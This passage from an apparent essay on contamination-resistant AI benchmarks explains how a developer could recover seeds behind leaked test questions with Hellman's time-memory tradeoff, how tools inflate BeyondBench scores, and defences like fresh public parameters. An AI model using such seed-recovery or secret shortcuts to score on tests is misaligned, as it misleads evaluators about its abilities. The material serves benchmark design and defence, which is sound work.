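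The guarantee covers only the random numbers, so a cryptographic generator would not remove CLADDER's shortcuts.

### Training as precomputation

Estimates of how long an item takes to solve usually start when the solver receives it, but a model has already done most of its computation by then, during training. Complexity theorists call information prepared before the input arrives "advice". The class P/poly contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve with a reasonably short advice string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. A model's weights are advice in this sense. Li and Zeng cite a proof that transformers that write out enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P/poly, given the right weights. Training may never produce those weights, as Kearns and Valiant's result on encryption shows. Still, cryptographers often define one-way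 functions so that they resist attackers with advice, and evaluators should likewise choose problems that stay hard for solvers with advice.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman showed in 1980 how much advice can save. Suppose a developer wants to find the seed behind a leaked question. Trying every seed takes a long time for each question, and storing a table of every seed with its first question takes enormous space. Hellman's method lies between these:

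1. Choose a rule that turns any question into another seed.
2. Start from a random seed, generate its first question, turn that question into a new seed, and repeat many times. Store only the first and last seeds of this chain.
3. Build many chains, divided into tables that each use a different rule.
4. When a question leaks, continue the chain from it under each rule until it reaches a stored last seed.
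5. Go back to the first seed of that chain and regenerate it. The seed just before the leaked question is usually the right one.

With *N* possible seeds, *M* stored chains and *T* steps of work per question, the method satisfies *M*²*T* = *N*². A balanced choice sets both *M* and *T* to *N*^(2/3).

For a 48-bit seed, *N* is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and *N*^(2/3) is about 4.3 billion. The table assumes BeyondBench's speed of 10,000 items per second on one processor core, and 12 bytes for each stored pair.

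| Method | Work done in advance | Storage | Work per leaked question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every seed | None | None | Up to 892 years on one core |
| Store every seed | 892 years on one core | 3.4 petabytes | One lookup |
| Hellman's chains | 892 years on one core | 52 gigabytes | About 5 days on one core |

With 10,000 cores, the advance work takes about a month, and finding the seed behind each leaked question then takes less than a minute. Because chains sometimes merge, the method finds only a little over half of all seeds, but that is enough to ruin a test that reuses the same program for years.

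A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, almost four times as much as these chains. There is no evidence that ordinary training would build anything like Hellman's tables, and a developer who wanted them could keep them on a disk instead. But a model has room for a lot of precomputed help, which could also include solved items, common values and partial solutions.

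Fresh public parameters make such tables useless. The tester publishes a new random value *p* just before the test, and the program computes its random choices from *H*(*p*, *s*) instead of from the seed *s* alone. A table built for one value of *p* doesn't work for another, and building a new one takes at least as long as trying every seed. In the seven-step test, the beacon value serves as *p*. Longer seeds also help, since with 128 bits the balanced version of Hellman's method would need about 5 × 10²⁵ stored chains.

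Reusing parameters can also weaken the problems themselves. The discrete logarithm items in P4Bench use a large prime, and much of the work of solving an item depends only on that prime. In 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues reported in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of computation for one 512-bit prime, they could find any logarithm for it in about a minute. They would have had to repeat that week of computation for a different prime.

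However, fresh parameters don't protect against a model that has learned a method. The models in the random-number studies predicted sequences generated with unseen values of *a* and *c*. When *m* was also unseen, the largest *m* they could handle fell from 2³² to 2¹⁶. A tester should therefore vary the parameters that a learned method depends on, though these may be hard to identify in advance.

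### When the model can run code

As with the 40-variable formula, a model that can run code can replace long, careful work with one short program. Srivastava and colleagues tested four models on BeyondBench without tools, with code, and with code, a calculator and web search together. The table gives accuracy in percent, with overall figures averaged across the easy, medium and hard suites.

| Model | Hard suite, no tools | Hard suite, code | Hard suite, all tools | Overall, no tools | Overall, code | Overall, all tools |
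|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4 | 62.8 | 69.3 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3 | 48.7 | 69.8 | 38.1 | 57.7 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 71.1 | 74.3 |

Code alone raised accuracy on the hard suite by 14 to 26 points. All the tools together cut the difference between the largest and smallest GPT-5 models from 28.7 points overall to 1.6. A leaderboard would therefore show these two models as almost equal or far apart depending on whether it allowed tools.

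The gain from adding other tools to code is puzzling, especially for GPT-5-nano, which improved by another 24 points overall. A program can do anything a calculator can, and web search reportedly improved results by only 0.3 percent. That small effect does support the paper's claim that the items aren't available online. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores 56.2 percent on the hard suite in the benchmark's leaderboard but 61.2 percent in the tool comparison. The direction of the tools' effect is clear, but its exact size is less certain.

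A short program can solve every item in the hard suite, so it is also surprising that GPT-5 with code didn't score close to 100 percent. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as a badly written program, an answer in the wrong format or a grading mistake.

The medium suite's results suggest a fault in the test. On geometric sequences, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models all scored exactly 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 48.99 across the variants of the task. Perfect scores on 60 percent of the variants and zeros on the rest would produce exactly those figures. Almost every model, from the smallest to GPT-5, also gave answers in the required format 60 percent of the time, with the same standard deviation. Most likely, the prompt or the answer parser failed on the other variants, so the 60 percent ceiling is probably not evidence of computational hardness.

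These models are from 2025, and current models are better at writing and running programs, so small items are even less resistant now. Forbidding code can restore some of the difficulty, but to enforce the ban, the tester must either run the model or trust the developer's servers. If code is allowed, the test partly measures whether a model can recognize a familiar problem and hand it to the right program, which is useful to know but different from whether it can reason through the problem. Small models also had difficulty using tools. Qwen2.5-3B used its tools successfully 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for GPT-5.

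### When an assumption turns out to be false

Even hardness assumptions that researchers have trusted for decades can fail. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two of the standard conjectures used to design puzzles that require a known amount of computation. Its algorithms solve 3SUM in time proportional to *n*^1.9992 instead of *n*², and all-pairs shortest paths in *n*^2.9995 instead of *n*³. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm and checked the paper's main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

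The algorithm computes selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast methods compute every entry, but this one starts from a method published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Researchers had already proved that a fast solution to this kind of problem would speed up both 3SUM and shortest paths, and they had used those proofs as evidence that the matrix problem must be hard. Because the problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same proofs now give faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

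The refutation removes a guarantee without making existing puzzles noticeably easier. For a 3SUM puzzle with a million numbers, *n*² is only 1.1 percent larger than *n*^1.9992. Even ignoring the new algorithm's overhead, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to halve the number of steps. For shortest paths, the network would need about 10⁶⁰² points.

The 3SUM conjecture set a minimum amount of work for every possible method, and 1.9992 is just the exponent of the first method to beat it. By November 17, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different algorithm that takes only about five pages to explain. The paper also refuted the corresponding conjecture for sums of *k* numbers whenever *k* is odd. Later algorithms may or may not save enough work to matter at practical sizes, but testers can no longer rely on the conjecture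 to rule that out.

Because the problems are connected, the same result also refuted conjectures about triangles in weighted networks and gave faster methods for comparing tree-shaped data. A tester who had used puzzles based on several of these problems, in case one proved easy, would have lost all the guarantees at once. The result did not affect orthogonal vectors or general satisfiability, so Ball and colleagues' puzzle based on orthogonal vectors keeps its conditional guarantee.

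AI models have also found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affects systems now in use. The model found these attacks by working on the mathematics, which is a different threat from learning to predict a cipher's output from examples.

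A more serious announcement followed on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

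Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the findings affect any of the tools for protecting tests. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built entirely from hash functions, which offers some indirect reassurance about hashing. The reassurance is incomplete because that standard doesn't depend on collision resistance in the way a salted commitment does. The signatures behind a randomness beacon or an enclave's report often rely on older mathematics, so testers should check which algorithms theirs use.

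How long a test needs protection also matters. A commitment that the tester opens after a week only has to resist forgery for that week, because a later attack can't change a seed that is already public. Encrypted questions that the tester wants to reuse for years are more exposed, because someone can copy the file today and decrypt it once an attack becomes available.

These findings could matter for test items that are themselves cryptographic problems, such as factoring a large number or finding a discrete logarithm. Developers with an unpublished method for solving such a problem could earn points that outsiders thought were out of reach, and a correct answer wouldn't show whether it came from better reasoning or a secret shortcut. The findings don't make ordinary reasoning tests easier, because the difficulty of a 40-variable formula or a Sudoku doesn't depend on the security of any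 cipher.
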